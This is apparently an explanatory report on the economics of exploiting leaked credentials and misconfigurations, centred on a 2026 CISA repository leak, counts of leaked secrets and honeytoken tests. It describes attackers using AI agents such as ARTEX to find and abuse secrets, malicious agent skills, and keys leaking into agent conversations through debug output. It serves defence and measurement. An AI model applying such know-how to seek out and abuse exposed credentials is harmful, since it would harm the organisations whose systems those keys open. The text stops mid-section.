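# AI agents and the economics of exploiting leaked credentials and misconfigurations

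## What are leaked credentials and misconfigurations, and how do attackers profit from them?

A credential is a password, API key, token or certificate that lets its holder into a computer system. Credentials leak when people copy them, usually by accident, to places that strangers can read, and a leaked credential works for a thief until somebody cancels it. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a system open by mistake, so an intruder may not need a credential. Criminals and state-backed hackers have exploited both for years, using scripts that search the internet around the clock. Since at least 2025, some of them have also used AI agents, which are language models that receive a goal and a set of tools and choose their own next steps based on the results. How much the agents change depends on which parts of the work scripts already did. A leak at a US government agency in May 2026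 makes the different parts of the work easy to distinguish.

### The Private-CISA repository

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps US government bodies and companies defend their systems. On 14 May 2026 GitGuardian, a firm that searches public code for leaked credentials, found a public repository named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A repository is a project folder that also keeps earlier versions of its files. According to GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours*, this one held 844 MB of material, including plain-text passwords, private keys, build logs, backups of internal documents and the code that sets up CISA's cloud systems. According to journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2026), one file contained administrator credentials for three accounts on GovCloud, the part of Amazon's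 cloud reserved for US government work. Another file listed user names and passwords for dozens of internal systems.

The repository belonged to an employee of Nightwing, a government contractor in Virginia, who created it on 13 November 2025. Its change history shows that the employee had switched off the GitHub setting that blocks users from publishing secrets. Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, examined the files and suspected that the employee was using GitHub to transfer work between an office laptop and a home computer. CISA said in its July review that the employee wanted to create cloud infrastructure "autonomously", and both explanations may be true.

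GitGuardian had to try several times to get the repository taken down. By 13 May its automatic system had sent the contractor nine emails. On the 14th the firm filed a report with CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, and received only an automatic acknowledgement. The next morning its researcher Guillaume Valadon contacted Krebs, and that afternoon the firm reached CISA directly. The repository went offline at around 6 p.m. on the US east coast. GitGuardian counts 26 hours from report to removal, but the two times it gives are nearly 32 hours apart when adjusted for time zones.

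The repository had been public for six months and two days, but the exposure window of any one credential (the time between its leak and the moment it stops working) could be much shorter or somewhat longer. Dylan Ayrey, who created a widely used tool for finding secrets in code, told Krebs on Security (2026) that the worst of the material was uploaded only in late April. Caturegli found that the Amazon keys still worked 48 hours after the takedown, and on 20 May Ayrey reported that another key, which opened all the code repositories of CISA's IT organisation, was still valid.

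Nobody has shown that a criminal or a foreign government used any of this. CISA said its logs showed that the leaked credentials "were not used outside" its environments and that no customer or mission data was exposed. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, interpreted the logs as ruling out abuse, but CISA's statement is narrower and concerns where the credentials worked. Caturegli, an outsider, had tested the Amazon keys on the three GovCloud accounts and found that they let him in. CISA's logs also can't show who copied the files from a contractor's personal GitHub account before it went offline. Ayrey thought hostile groups had probably noticed, because his company has evidence that attackers watch the same public feed of GitHub changes that it does. Changing the passwords makes the leaked ones useless, but anyone who copied the files still has 844 MB of notes on how the agency builds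 its software.

### Credentials, permissions and misconfigurations

Some of the credentials in Private-CISA were passwords that people type. Others were secrets, which are credentials that software holds. A build system that fetches code, or a website that reads its database, logs in through its own account. These accounts appeal to thieves because no person is there to confirm the login on a phone, so the secret alone is often enough. The key that Ayrey found still working on 20 May belonged to one such account, a GitHub app that CISA had installed. Ayrey said that anyone holding the key could read every repository in the organisation, including private ones, and change their settings. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* that GitGuardian had found 474 leaked GitHub app keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

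A credential's value to a thief depends mostly on its permissions, which determine what the account may do once logged in. A key that can only read one folder of public images is worth almost nothing, while an administrator's key may give access to everything an organisation runs. The principle of least privilege limits the damage from a leak by giving each account only the permissions its task needs.

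A leaked credential is live as long as the service still accepts it. Deleting the file that contained it doesn't change this, since copies may exist and the repository's history may keep the old version. The danger ends when the owner revokes the credential, which makes it stop working at once, or rotates it, which replaces it with a new one and disables the old. CISA rotated every credential in every environment where the contractor had been an administrator, including those that had not leaked, and admitted that the work took longer than expected because its systems connect to those of federal and industry partners. Many owners never revoke or rotate their leaked credentials. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reported that more than 500,000 live credentials were in public GitHub repositories in the autumn of 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables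 over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, an intruder planted malware in 73 of the company's repositories, apparently using secrets that had been stolen a month earlier and not replaced.

Typical misconfigurations are a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read, an administration page with no login, and an account with far more permissions than its job requires. The owner has to correct a setting, and there may be no key to revoke. Misconfigurations and leaked credentials can make each other worse. An account with excessive permissions can be harmless for years until its secret leaks, and an open storage folder may itself contain credentials. CISA's case involved some of both, since the agency's settings had allowed its users to upload files to public repositories, which it has since restricted. The contractor's decision to switch off GitHub's block is harder to classify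 because it was deliberate, but it left the same opening.

### From an exposure to a profit

An exposure earns an attacker nothing by itself. Five stages lie between it and a profit:

1. finding the exposure among the mass of public code and open servers;
2. checking that it works, which for a credential means learning whether it is live;
3. understanding what it opens, and whether anything there is worth having;
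4. using the access to take data, run programs or reach further systems;
5. turning the access into money.

Scanners, programs that search by fixed rules, took over the work of finding exposures long ago. GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories, and both security firms and criminals monitor it automatically. Fixed rules work well because many kinds of key have a recognisable format. Checking whether a key works is nearly as easy to automate for common services, because the service either accepts the key or rejects it. A scanner can find and check an open storage folder in almost a single step, since reading the folder confirms that it is exposed.

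People did the work of understanding the leak. GitGuardian's system had flagged Private-CISA and sent its nine emails before the firm's researchers took up the case. They first thought it was a hoax because the file names looked too good to be true, but they wrote that the personal documents, the machine names and the careful organisation of the files changed their minds. A rule that looks for strings shaped like keys cannot make that judgement. An attacker would have had to make it too, because defenders do plant fake credentials, known as honeytokens, to raise an alarm when anybody tries them. Caturegli then worked out by hand which internal systems the exposed accounts could reach. A credential's value often lies in the further systems it gives access to. According to a GitGuardian summary on Security Boulevard, a leaked credential for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many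 machines, tends to open private software packages and code repositories as well.

Whether a script can exploit stolen credentials depends on how similar the victims' systems are. The Miasma worm, the malware in the Microsoft case, follows a fixed routine. According to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, it collects a developer's credentials and uses them to copy itself into every repository the developer can write to, where it waits for the next victim. This requires no judgement because GitHub works the same way for everyone. GitHub reportedly contained the worm within 105 seconds. Companies' internal networks differ, so an intruder has had to explore each one, decide what to try, and reconsider when it failed, which took hours of a skilled person's time.

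Attackers commonly profit from an intrusion in four ways. They can use the victim's computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency on the victim's bill. They can sell stolen data or use it for fraud. They can extort the victim by demanding payment to restore access to data or to keep it unpublished. Or they can sell their access to another criminal, who carries out the later stages. Almost any account with the right permissions provides computing power, but effective extortion requires knowing what the victim would pay to protect. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) describes an intrusion in which the attackers both took data from a victim's storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used its AI services.

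A state-backed group may want information or a foothold it can use years later, rather than money. Caturegli thought CISA's internal store of software packages would have been an ideal place for such a foothold.

Finding and checking leaked credentials cost so little that an attacker could do it for every leak, but working out how to use a credential, and then using it, took hours of a person's time, so it made sense to do this only for leaks that looked promising at a glance. Many live credentials probably escaped abuse only because nobody had time for them, though this is hard to measure because an unexploited credential leaves no incident behind.

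### How an AI agent differs from a scanner

A scanner applies the same rules to everything it scans and outputs a list of findings. An AI agent works in a loop, in which a language model uses a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step accordingly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes such agents as forming hypotheses, carrying out multi-step plans and adapting to unexpected outcomes. This is what people build agents to do, but tests are needed to show how reliably they do it.

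A scanner run on Private-CISA would have returned a list of probable keys, perhaps noting which were live. An agent could also have read the file names and documents and concluded, much as GitGuardian's staff did, that the owner worked on a federal agency's cloud systems. Most of that work is reading, which language models do quickly and cheaply. Agents therefore mainly affect the understanding and using stages, which had needed a person. They affect the finding stage much less, because scanners were already fast.

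Scanners still have some advantages over agents. They cost almost nothing to run and give the same result each time, while an agent uses paid computing at every step and can misread a file or spend its budget on a dead end. Attackers can use both, because an agent can run a scanner as one of its tools. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that agents had searched GitHub for the secrets of software accounts and then acted inside the organisations those secrets gave access to. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source AI framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes attackers as using it to speed up work they were already doing, which fits the idea that agents have so far saved labour more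 than they have introduced new kinds of attack.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers study leaked credentials, misconfigurations and their exploitation in four main ways, each of which covers a different part of the problem. Counts of leaked credentials measure the supply, not theft. Honeytokens, which are decoy credentials, show how soon somebody tries a leaked credential, but only for attackers who use the decoys. Tests on practice systems show what agents can do, though conditions may be easier or harder than on a real network. Incident reports describe what attackers actually did in the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish.

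Much of this evidence comes from firms that sell defences. GitGuardian sells leaked-secret detection, and its account of the CISA leak ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Microsoft sells security software, owns GitHub and runs one of the clouds under attack. Their figures are worth using because they draw on data nobody else has, but the firms choose what to count and when to publish, and alarming numbers help sales. Victims have an incentive to make leaks look less serious, and CISA reviewed its own leak while answering questions from both houses of Congress.

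Accounts differ on who received the nine warnings about CISA's GitHub leak. In *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak*, Krebs (2026) reported Valadon as saying that CISA had ignored nine automated alerts. In GitGuardian's commentary on the agency's review, Valadon blamed the length of the exposure on nine unanswered emails, without naming the recipient. According to the firm's original timeline, all nine went to the contractor who had uploaded the files. CISA says it began its response on 15 May, when Krebs contacted the agency.

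## How many credentials leak, and how long do they keep working?

Meli, McNiece and Reaves published the first large-scale count of secrets in public code, *How Bad Can It Git?*, in 2019. For nearly six months from October 2017 they searched new files on GitHub as programmers uploaded them, along with a snapshot of 3.4 million repositories. They found 201,642 different secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new ones appearing every day. The real total was higher, because they looked only for private cryptographic keys and for keys with a recognisable format from 11 platforms, including Amazon and Google. They left out passwords, which can be almost any string.

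The researchers didn't try any of the secrets, since even a harmless test might have cost an owner money or revealed private data. They read the code around a sample of 240 and estimated that 89% of the secrets they had found were sensitive, meaning that the owner had leaked them by accident and was at risk. About 6% of secrets disappeared from GitHub within an hour and 12% within a day, but 81% were still there after 16 days. These figures measure how long the secrets stayed visible and are little guide to how long they worked. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that many secrets stayed valid long after they leaked, which goes beyond what Meli's team measured.

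### Secrets on GitHub in 2025

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), programmers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. A commit is one saved set of changes to a repository. The firm uses two kinds of detector. Specific detectors, which found 55% of the secrets, recognise the key format of a particular service. Generic detectors look for random-looking strings where a password or private key would normally be, and a machine-learning filter then discards strings that only resemble secrets. The firm counts many secrets without testing whether they work.

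GitGuardian originally counted 23.77 million secrets for 2024. For the 2026 edition, it ran every year since 2021 through an improved filter, which cut the 2024 count by about a tenth, to about 21 million, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). The 34% rise compares two years counted with the same filter.

Public commits grew even faster than leaked secrets, rising 43% to 1.94 billion. In *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026*, Cankurt (2026) calculated that the rate fell from about 1.58 secrets per hundred commits to 1.48, but considered the drop too small to show better habits. On these figures, leaks grew in 2025 because people wrote more code, not because they were more careless with each commit.

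Leaked keys for AI services grew faster than other leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these keys, 81% more than in 2024, including 113,000 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GitHub blocks uploads that contain well-known kinds of key, but adding new companies' key formats takes time. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, so some of the growth may come from better detection. Even if all of that growth is real, AI keys account for only about 8% of the year's increase in leaked secrets.

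GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, against 5.6% of the public ones. The firm blames developers' false sense of safety in private repositories, but public GitHub also includes many exercises and abandoned experiments that probably never needed a password. Attackers who break into internal repositories can find years of accumulated keys. In October 2025 a criminal group stole 570 GB from 28,000 internal repositories belonging to the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company, including credentials for customers' systems. About 28% of the incidents that GitGuardian recorded in 2025 began outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where staff paste passwords to each other while fixing something urgent.

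### How long the credentials work

GitGuardian has twice retested a group of credentials that it confirmed as live in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. If they keep failing at that rate, about half will still work in late 2028. The firm says so many still work mainly because it is hard to replace a credential that many programs depend on.

One heading in GitGuardian's publication wrongly describes the figure as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022. The retest covers only credentials that could be checked automatically and that worked when the firm first checked them. The 64% is a good guide to what happens when an owner fails to act early on, but it doesn't measure the share of all leaked credentials that still work after four years.

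Websites also leak credentials. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched for keys in a September 2025 archive of about 10 million websites, which covers each site's landing page and every file that the page fetched. It tested the keys for 14 services and found 1,748 live credentials on 9,804 websites. One gave extensive control over the Amazon cloud systems of a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Of the live credentials, 84% were in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, and most of those were in bundles, which build software creates by merging many scripts. A wrong build setting can copy a private key into the bundle even though the key was never in the repository, so scanning the repository would not find it.

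The credentials had been exposed for 12 months on average, and the longest for five years. The researchers obtained these figures by tracing live keys from September 2025 back through older snapshots. The average is too long for leaks in general, because this method misses keys that appeared and vanished between snapshots. It is also shorter than the full exposure of the keys in the sample, which were still online in September 2025.

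The team then emailed the owners and monitored the results daily for two weeks. More than half of the emails bounced, but about 71% of the sites received at least one. The number of visible keys fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, whereas only about 10% had previously disappeared in a month. The number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. (The starting figures differ because some services blocked the team's checks.) Many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page without revoking it. After 172 days the number of visible keys had risen to 1,019, which the researchers think was due to accidental re-exposure. The warnings clearly helped, but 660 keys, more than half of those that worked at the start, still worked at that point.

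In December 2025 Intruder, a firm that sells security scanning, announced a similar search of about 5 million web applications. Marr's *Secrets in your Bundle(.js)*, the firm's report, lists more than 42,000 tokens of 334 types, including 688 for code repositories, many of them still active. Intruder's total is 24 times that of Demir and colleagues, from about half as many sites, mainly because it includes everything the scanner flagged. The firm's staff did not have time to review it all. Demir and colleagues had about 2 million candidates before they started checking.

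Copies can keep a leaked key in circulation long after its owner has deleted the original. Dylan Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* (2026) describes a scan by his company, Truffle Security, of the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and training data. The scan found 221,303 distinct working credentials in 6,003 datasets. Most had leaked elsewhere first, on GitHub or a web page, and entered the datasets when somebody collected that material in bulk. About 44% appeared in more than one dataset. One key, which somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, ended up in 1,131 datasets because a published collection of chats included it and others reused the collection. An owner can't recall these copies, but revoking the key makes them all useless.

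According to The Stack's *Teaching bad habits*, Truffle Security found 11,908 live keys and passwords in an earlier scan of archived web pages. The new total is nearly 19 times as large, but so is the volume of data, and the material is different, so the two scans don't show a trend.

### Detected, live, powerful and abused

A leaked credential causes harm only if it works, it gives access to something valuable, and someone uses it. Published counts differ in how many of these conditions they cover. The share of detected secrets that work varies greatly between searches.

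| Where the secrets were | Detected | Confirmed live | Share live | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 14 services | about 2 million | 1,748 | 0.09% | Demir and colleagues |
| Web pages, the same services without GitHub and Cloudflare | 7,518 | 1,609 | 21% | calculated from Demir and colleagues |
| Configuration files for AI tools, public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 | 8.8% | GitGuardian |
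| Code servers left open to the internet | 57,000 | about 6,800 | 12% | GitGuardian |
| Software image stores left open to the internet | 23,000 | about 3,500 | 15% | GitGuardian |
| Machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware | 33,185 | at least 3,760 | 11% | GitGuardian |

The first two rows describe the same search. The scanner's rule for GitHub tokens produced 1.9 million of the candidates because it also matched tracking numbers and file labels, which are common on web pages. The scanner's rules for GitHub and Cloudflare were the least precise, and without those two services about one candidate in five worked. The rest were either false matches or real keys that their owners had already revoked.

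Applying the rate from one row to the count in another is unreliable. GitGuardian's 28.65 million secrets would include about 25,000 live ones at the web-page rate and 2.5 million at the configuration-file rate. The estimate of more than 500,000 live credentials in public GitHub repositories in the autumn of 2026 lies between the two, but it includes leaks from earlier years.

Many live credentials give very little access. Ayrey reports that Amazon recognised 3,343 of the cloud keys in the training data, but only 907 could list the account's storage buckets, the containers that hold its files. The team also found working logins for thousands of databases. Many appeared to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median database of the most common type held 2.8 MB, while the largest held 618 GB. The 119 live GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 repositories,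 but some gave access to none and one to 3,496. Some owners had published a key on purpose. One said its key could only add records to a single data stream, so a stranger could send junk data or run up costs but do nothing worse. Several others believed their keys were harmless until the researchers told them the keys had broader permissions.

The reverse mistake is to treat a secret as harmless because nobody can confirm that it is live. A program can check a key for a large public service, but it can't test a password for a company's internal database. GitGuardian calculates that its customers would overlook 46% of their critical secrets if they dealt only with those a program could confirm. The firm rates severity with its own scoring model and sells a service that ranks secrets this way, but automated checks do fail to confirm some live secrets. The number of confirmed live credentials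 could therefore be higher or lower than the number of dangerous ones.

None of these studies counted abuse, which researchers study with honeytokens and incident reports. Ayrey estimated that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the 768 live OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the training data. That estimate is based on every account having the lowest spending limit and somebody using all of it every month. The limits may well be higher, but these are potential charges, and there is no evidence that anyone has run them up.

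### What the counts miss and what they inflate

Kenney and colleagues call GitGuardian's total "a vendor measurement, not a census", since it depends on which secrets the firm can detect, how it defines them and how it handles duplicates. Duplicates alone can change a total by a large factor. On the 6,943 machines that Shai-Hulud 2 had infected, GitGuardian found 294,842 occurrences of secrets but only 33,185 different secrets, because people and programs had copied the same keys into several files. Truffle Security's total of 221,303 from its training-data scan would have been far larger if it had counted copies.

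Scanners report false secrets and miss real ones. Cankurt quotes a 2023 academic test of nine scanners in which GitHub's was the most precise, but a quarter of its findings were false. The scanner that found the most known secrets (88%) was right less than half of the time. TruffleHog, the tool used in both the Truffle Security scan and *Keys on Doormats*, found 52%. All of these tools have changed since then. Checking each key with its service removes false findings but can't recover secrets that the scanner missed.

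In a newer test, *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) listed 194 secrets that one organisation's web applications were sending to browsers and ran nine scanners on the same material. The best scanner that only reads files found 37%, the best that also examines the running application found 78%, and 27 secrets were missed by all nine. Gorijala acknowledges a conflict of interest as a tool developer, and the results come from a single organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud. In that organisation, nearly 6% of applications (113 of about 2,000) exposed at least one live credential. Demir and colleagues found live credentials on about 0.1% of websites, but they checked only landing pages and 14 services. They had seen signs of 557 types of credential and described their total as a minimum.

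Vendors probably undercount live credentials in the places they cover, while counts of detected secrets include many that were never useful to a thief. Neither type of count covers chat messages and internal documents well, and GitGuardian found a higher proportion of critical leaks there.

### Do AI coding tools add to the supply?

GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line naming Claude as co-author or by the account that made them. The firm warned against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because a person decides what to upload.

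The yearly average of 32 secrets per 1,000 commits also conflicts with GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code. The monthly rate peaked at 31 in August, about 2.4 times the rate for people, and fell to 13 in December, level with people. A yearly average can't exceed the highest month, so the yearly and monthly figures must measure different things, and GitGuardian does not explain how they differ. The monthly figures are more useful because they show the gap closing. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had started to fall before then.

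Part of the gap may come from the size of the commits. From April, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as other commits, so about twice as many would leak a secret even if each line was equally likely to contain one. GitGuardian reports that both commit lengths and leak rates had evened out by the end of the year, although elsewhere it describes Claude Code's commits as still larger. The people and projects also differed. Many developers who build applications with an AI agent are new to programming, and they often connect an application to several outside services, each with its own key.

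The commits counted as human probably include a lot of AI work, because many AI tools don't label their commits. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), Claude Code accounts for 57% of the AI use that programmers declared in commits to important open-source software, and OpenAI's agent Codex for 1.4%. But in a sample of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from December 2024 to July 2025, Codex had opened 21,799 of the 33,596 that came from AI agents.

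*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), the source of that sample, compared agents' pull requests with people's. For agents as a whole, it found the opposite of GitGuardian's result. About 0.9% of the agents' requests contained something that looked like a hard-coded credential, against 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 3.3%, but that is only 8 of 241 requests, and its typical request was about eight times as long as the other agents'. Kraishan matched patterns without checking whether any key worked, and studied only repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Maintainers of popular projects are more likely to catch a key before it gets into the code. The two studies are compatible if Claude Code's large changes leaked more in 2025 and agents as a whole did not.

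Claude Code contributed 0.4% of public commits and 0.9% of leaked secrets in 2025, so its higher leak rate accounts for only about half a percent of all leaks. AI probably adds more leaks by helping people write more code. By December, Claude Code was contributing to 2.16 million commits a month, but GitGuardian did not measure how much of the 43% growth in commits was due to AI.

Agents have also created new places where secrets leak. An agent needs a credential to use a database or a search service, and many developers write it into a configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and 2,117 of them still worked. It largely blames setup guides that told users to put their keys there. An analysis cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) helps explain why developers do this. Of 5,205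 open-source MCP servers, the programs that make a tool available to a model, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a login system that can issue tokens with limited permissions.

A smaller leak comes from the file where Claude Code lists the commands its user has approved. If a command contained a password, the file does too. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by the AI security company Lakera, describes how this file can end up in packages that developers publish on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them, with live credentials in 30, according to bdtechtalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. Fewer than one package in a thousand therefore exposed live credentials, but none of those developers had chosen to publish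 the file, and ordinary scanners often miss it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people share to give agents new abilities. They found credential leaks in 520, of which 83 were malicious. In 107 of the others, the developer had written a credential into the skill itself. About 72% of these 107 showed signs of AI-assisted programming, from which the researchers conclude that AI tools spread the practice. They don't report how many of the other skills were made with AI, and since skills are made for AI agents, the proportion may be just as high. They also found a type of leak specific to agents. Programmers often make a program print its data when debugging, and agent software passes this output to the language model, so a printed key enters the conversation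 and anyone who can question the agent may be able to get it. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with a credential in the code, but the old versions remained in more than 50 of other people's copies of the repositories.

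## How soon after a leak does someone try the credential?

Researchers measure how soon strangers try a leaked credential by using honeytokens, which are decoy keys. They leave a key where programmers often leak real ones and log every attempt to use it. The delay between the leak and the first attempt is the time to first use. By planting keys in several places, they can compare how closely strangers watch each place.

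Nearly all the published experiments use keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud, which records when each attempt happened, where it came from and what the user requested. Some researchers plant honeytokens, or decoy keys, with no permissions. This is cheap and safe but reveals little beyond the attempt. Others plant working keys to an isolated account, so they also learn what the finder wanted to do.

### Keys leaked on GitHub

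*AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, by the security-product review website Comparitech, reports one of the shortest times. Its researchers put AWS keys in public GitHub repositories, and a stranger began using one after a minute. Within four minutes of the leak, the stranger had listed the account's machines, users and permissions. The researchers then leaked a key with different permissions. Within a minute, someone sent more than 1,000 requests to start cloud computers, always of the largest size, and Amazon automatically suspended the account. Cryptocurrency mining seems a likelier aim than running up a bill, which was Comparitech's explanation, because a victim's bill earns an attacker nothing and miners want the most powerful machines.

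*CloudKeys in the Air* describes an August 2023 test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team copied a randomly chosen public repository, added an AWS key to one of its files and immediately deleted the key, leaving it only in the file's history. An attacker used the key within five minutes. GitHub had already alerted AWS, which restricted the key within two minutes of the leak, so the team had to lift the restriction to observe the attack. The attacker's program made more than 400 requests across AWS regions in seven minutes, and it started large machines to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency.

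Unit 42 named the campaign EleKtra-Leak and followed it through the mining pool, a service where miners combine their computing power. Between 30 August and 6 October 2023 the team counted 474 separate miners, each probably a cloud machine that a victim was paying for. Because AWS's restriction would have stopped the attack on keys leaked on GitHub, the researchers suspect that other keys leaked in places AWS did not check. Monero conceals payments, so nobody knows what the campaign earned.

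Unit 42 estimates that the attackers had been active since at least December 2020, years before anyone reported criminals using AI agents. Attackers therefore don't need agents to abuse a leaked credential within minutes, and replacing these attackers' script with an agent could shorten the delay by a few minutes at most.

*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (Codatus, 2026) gives a better idea of what usually happens because its experiment was larger. A start-up put one AWS key in each of 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for between a minute and 12 hours. The earliest use came after six minutes, and most first visits came at about eight. These times are longer than Comparitech's, perhaps because watchers notice new code sooner than an old repository becoming public. Outsiders used the keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories, and from none of the 15 that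 were public for only a minute. Making a repository private again did not make its key safe, since 38 of the 139 recorded uses came afterwards.

Very few of those uses went beyond checking the key, and only five, all from one machine, explored the account behind it. A single operation made 126 of the uses, repeatedly testing for a day whether the keys still worked. The start-up plans to sell an alarm for repositories that become public by accident, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the first visitors in its log look less threatening than the EleKtra-Leak miner.

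Some of those who try a leaked credential may not be criminals. Noah Pack, a student intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, planted a key on GitHub and received alerts within minutes. Nearly all of the attempts came from what turned out to be one company (Pack, 2024, *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*). The repository had a name that any researcher would have recognised as a test. Codatus traced eight of the 139 uses it recorded to a machine running TruffleHog, a scanner that both defenders and thieves can use. Logs record an address and a request but not a motive, so the first attempt may come earlier than the first criminal one. Counting addresses doesn't help much either. Comparitech logged 547 and concluded that attackers were hiding behind proxies, which relay traffic from other machines.

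Decoys can also miss criminals who recognise them. The EleKtra-Leak attackers seem to have ignored AWS accounts that leaked keys repeatedly, which is why Unit 42 created a new account for every test. Experiments that reuse one account may therefore record only the less careful attackers.

### Slower places

GitHub is the place that most experimenters have tested. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists eleven similar experiments since 2020, mostly there. Two studies from around 2024 compared it with other sites. Clutch Security, a firm that sells protection for software credentials, spread AWS keys across code repositories, package libraries, text-sharing sites and forums. Idan Ben Ari of the consultancy Cybenari planted one honeytoken in each of about a dozen places. The table gives the time to first use, with Clutch's results from Help Net Security's *The shocking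 speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) and Cybenari's from ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* and a translation of Ben Ari's study, prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*

| Place | Cybenari | Clutch Security |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 127 seconds | a few minutes |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | under 60 seconds | no use |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 119 seconds | several hours |
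| Pastebin (shared text) | 50 minutes | several hours |
| Docker Hub (software images) | 6.9 days | a few minutes |
| Web server | 47 hours | not tested |
| GitLab (code) | no use | 1 to 5 days |
| JSFiddle (code snippets) | no use | 1 to 5 days |
| Reddit, Stack Overflow, Quora | not tested | 1 to 5 days |

The two studies agree about GitHub but contradict each other about npm and Docker Hub. Ben Ari left only one key in each place, so his results depend heavily on chance and on details such as the name of the package. The next Docker Hub image could take an hour or a month to attract somebody. ThreatDown calls his times the "fastest" for each place, but with a single key there was only one first use to time. Clutch's press release, *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, puts some compromises at under a minute, while Help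 Net Security reported a few minutes for the quickest sites.

The npm time is the least reliable figure in the table, although ThreatDown based its headline on it. Ben Ari acknowledges that some harmless services download and run every new package, which would trigger a honeytoken inside it. He also had evidence of real thieves, because one address repeatedly used keys from both npm and PyPI, but that doesn't establish who tried the npm key in the first minute. Clutch also put a key on npm, and nobody tried it.

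In every test, people were slow to try credentials leaked on GitLab. In the experiment on ramimac.me, the author left an AWS key in a public GitLab project in April 2024, and a week later no one had tried it. The author suggested two possible reasons, that GitLab has far fewer public projects to search and that it has nothing as convenient as GitHub's live feed. GitHub delays that feed slightly to give its own secret detection a head start.

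Ben Ari's public storage folders had no visitors until he posted their addresses elsewhere, and his web server had none until he moved the key to a more obvious location. The 47 hours in the table are counted from that move. Pack put a key in the source of a working shop's website, where it attracted one attempt after three days. He pointed out that a program might have collected the key much earlier and tested it later, so the delay could be time the key spent waiting to be tested.

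An AWS key looks the same on GitLab as on GitHub, and a scanner could detect it just as easily in either place. Attackers probably take longer to try keys leaked outside GitHub because few of them search the slower places, or they search only occasionally, when GitHub yields so much for so little work. If covering another site took less work, the delay there should fall towards GitHub's few minutes. AI agents could reduce that work by doing some of the programming, although no honeytoken experiment has yet shown them doing so.

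Attackers also pass over leaks that fixed rules handle badly. When Unit 42 first planted keys in a common encoding, nobody used them. The researchers thought attackers avoided decoding tools because those tools produce many false matches. Language models could sort the real keys from the false matches, so agents may shorten the delay more for these leaks than for plain keys on GitHub.

Even in the places where strangers are slow to try leaked keys, they act faster than the owners of the live keys that Demir's team found on websites. Those keys had been exposed for a year on average. If strangers usually try a website's key within two or three days, they have probably already tried many of those keys and found nothing worth exploiting. Another possibility is that they haven't found the keys, since most websites are less conspicuous than a decoy set up to attract visitors. The experiments can't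 settle this, because none of them left keys on ordinary, obscure websites for a year.

### Keys to AI models

Thieves can also use a stolen cloud key to run large AI models, which is expensive, while the account's owner pays. According to prog.world, requests to run a model were surprisingly common among the attempts Ben Ari could classify. Other researchers then planted keys to see what thieves do with models.

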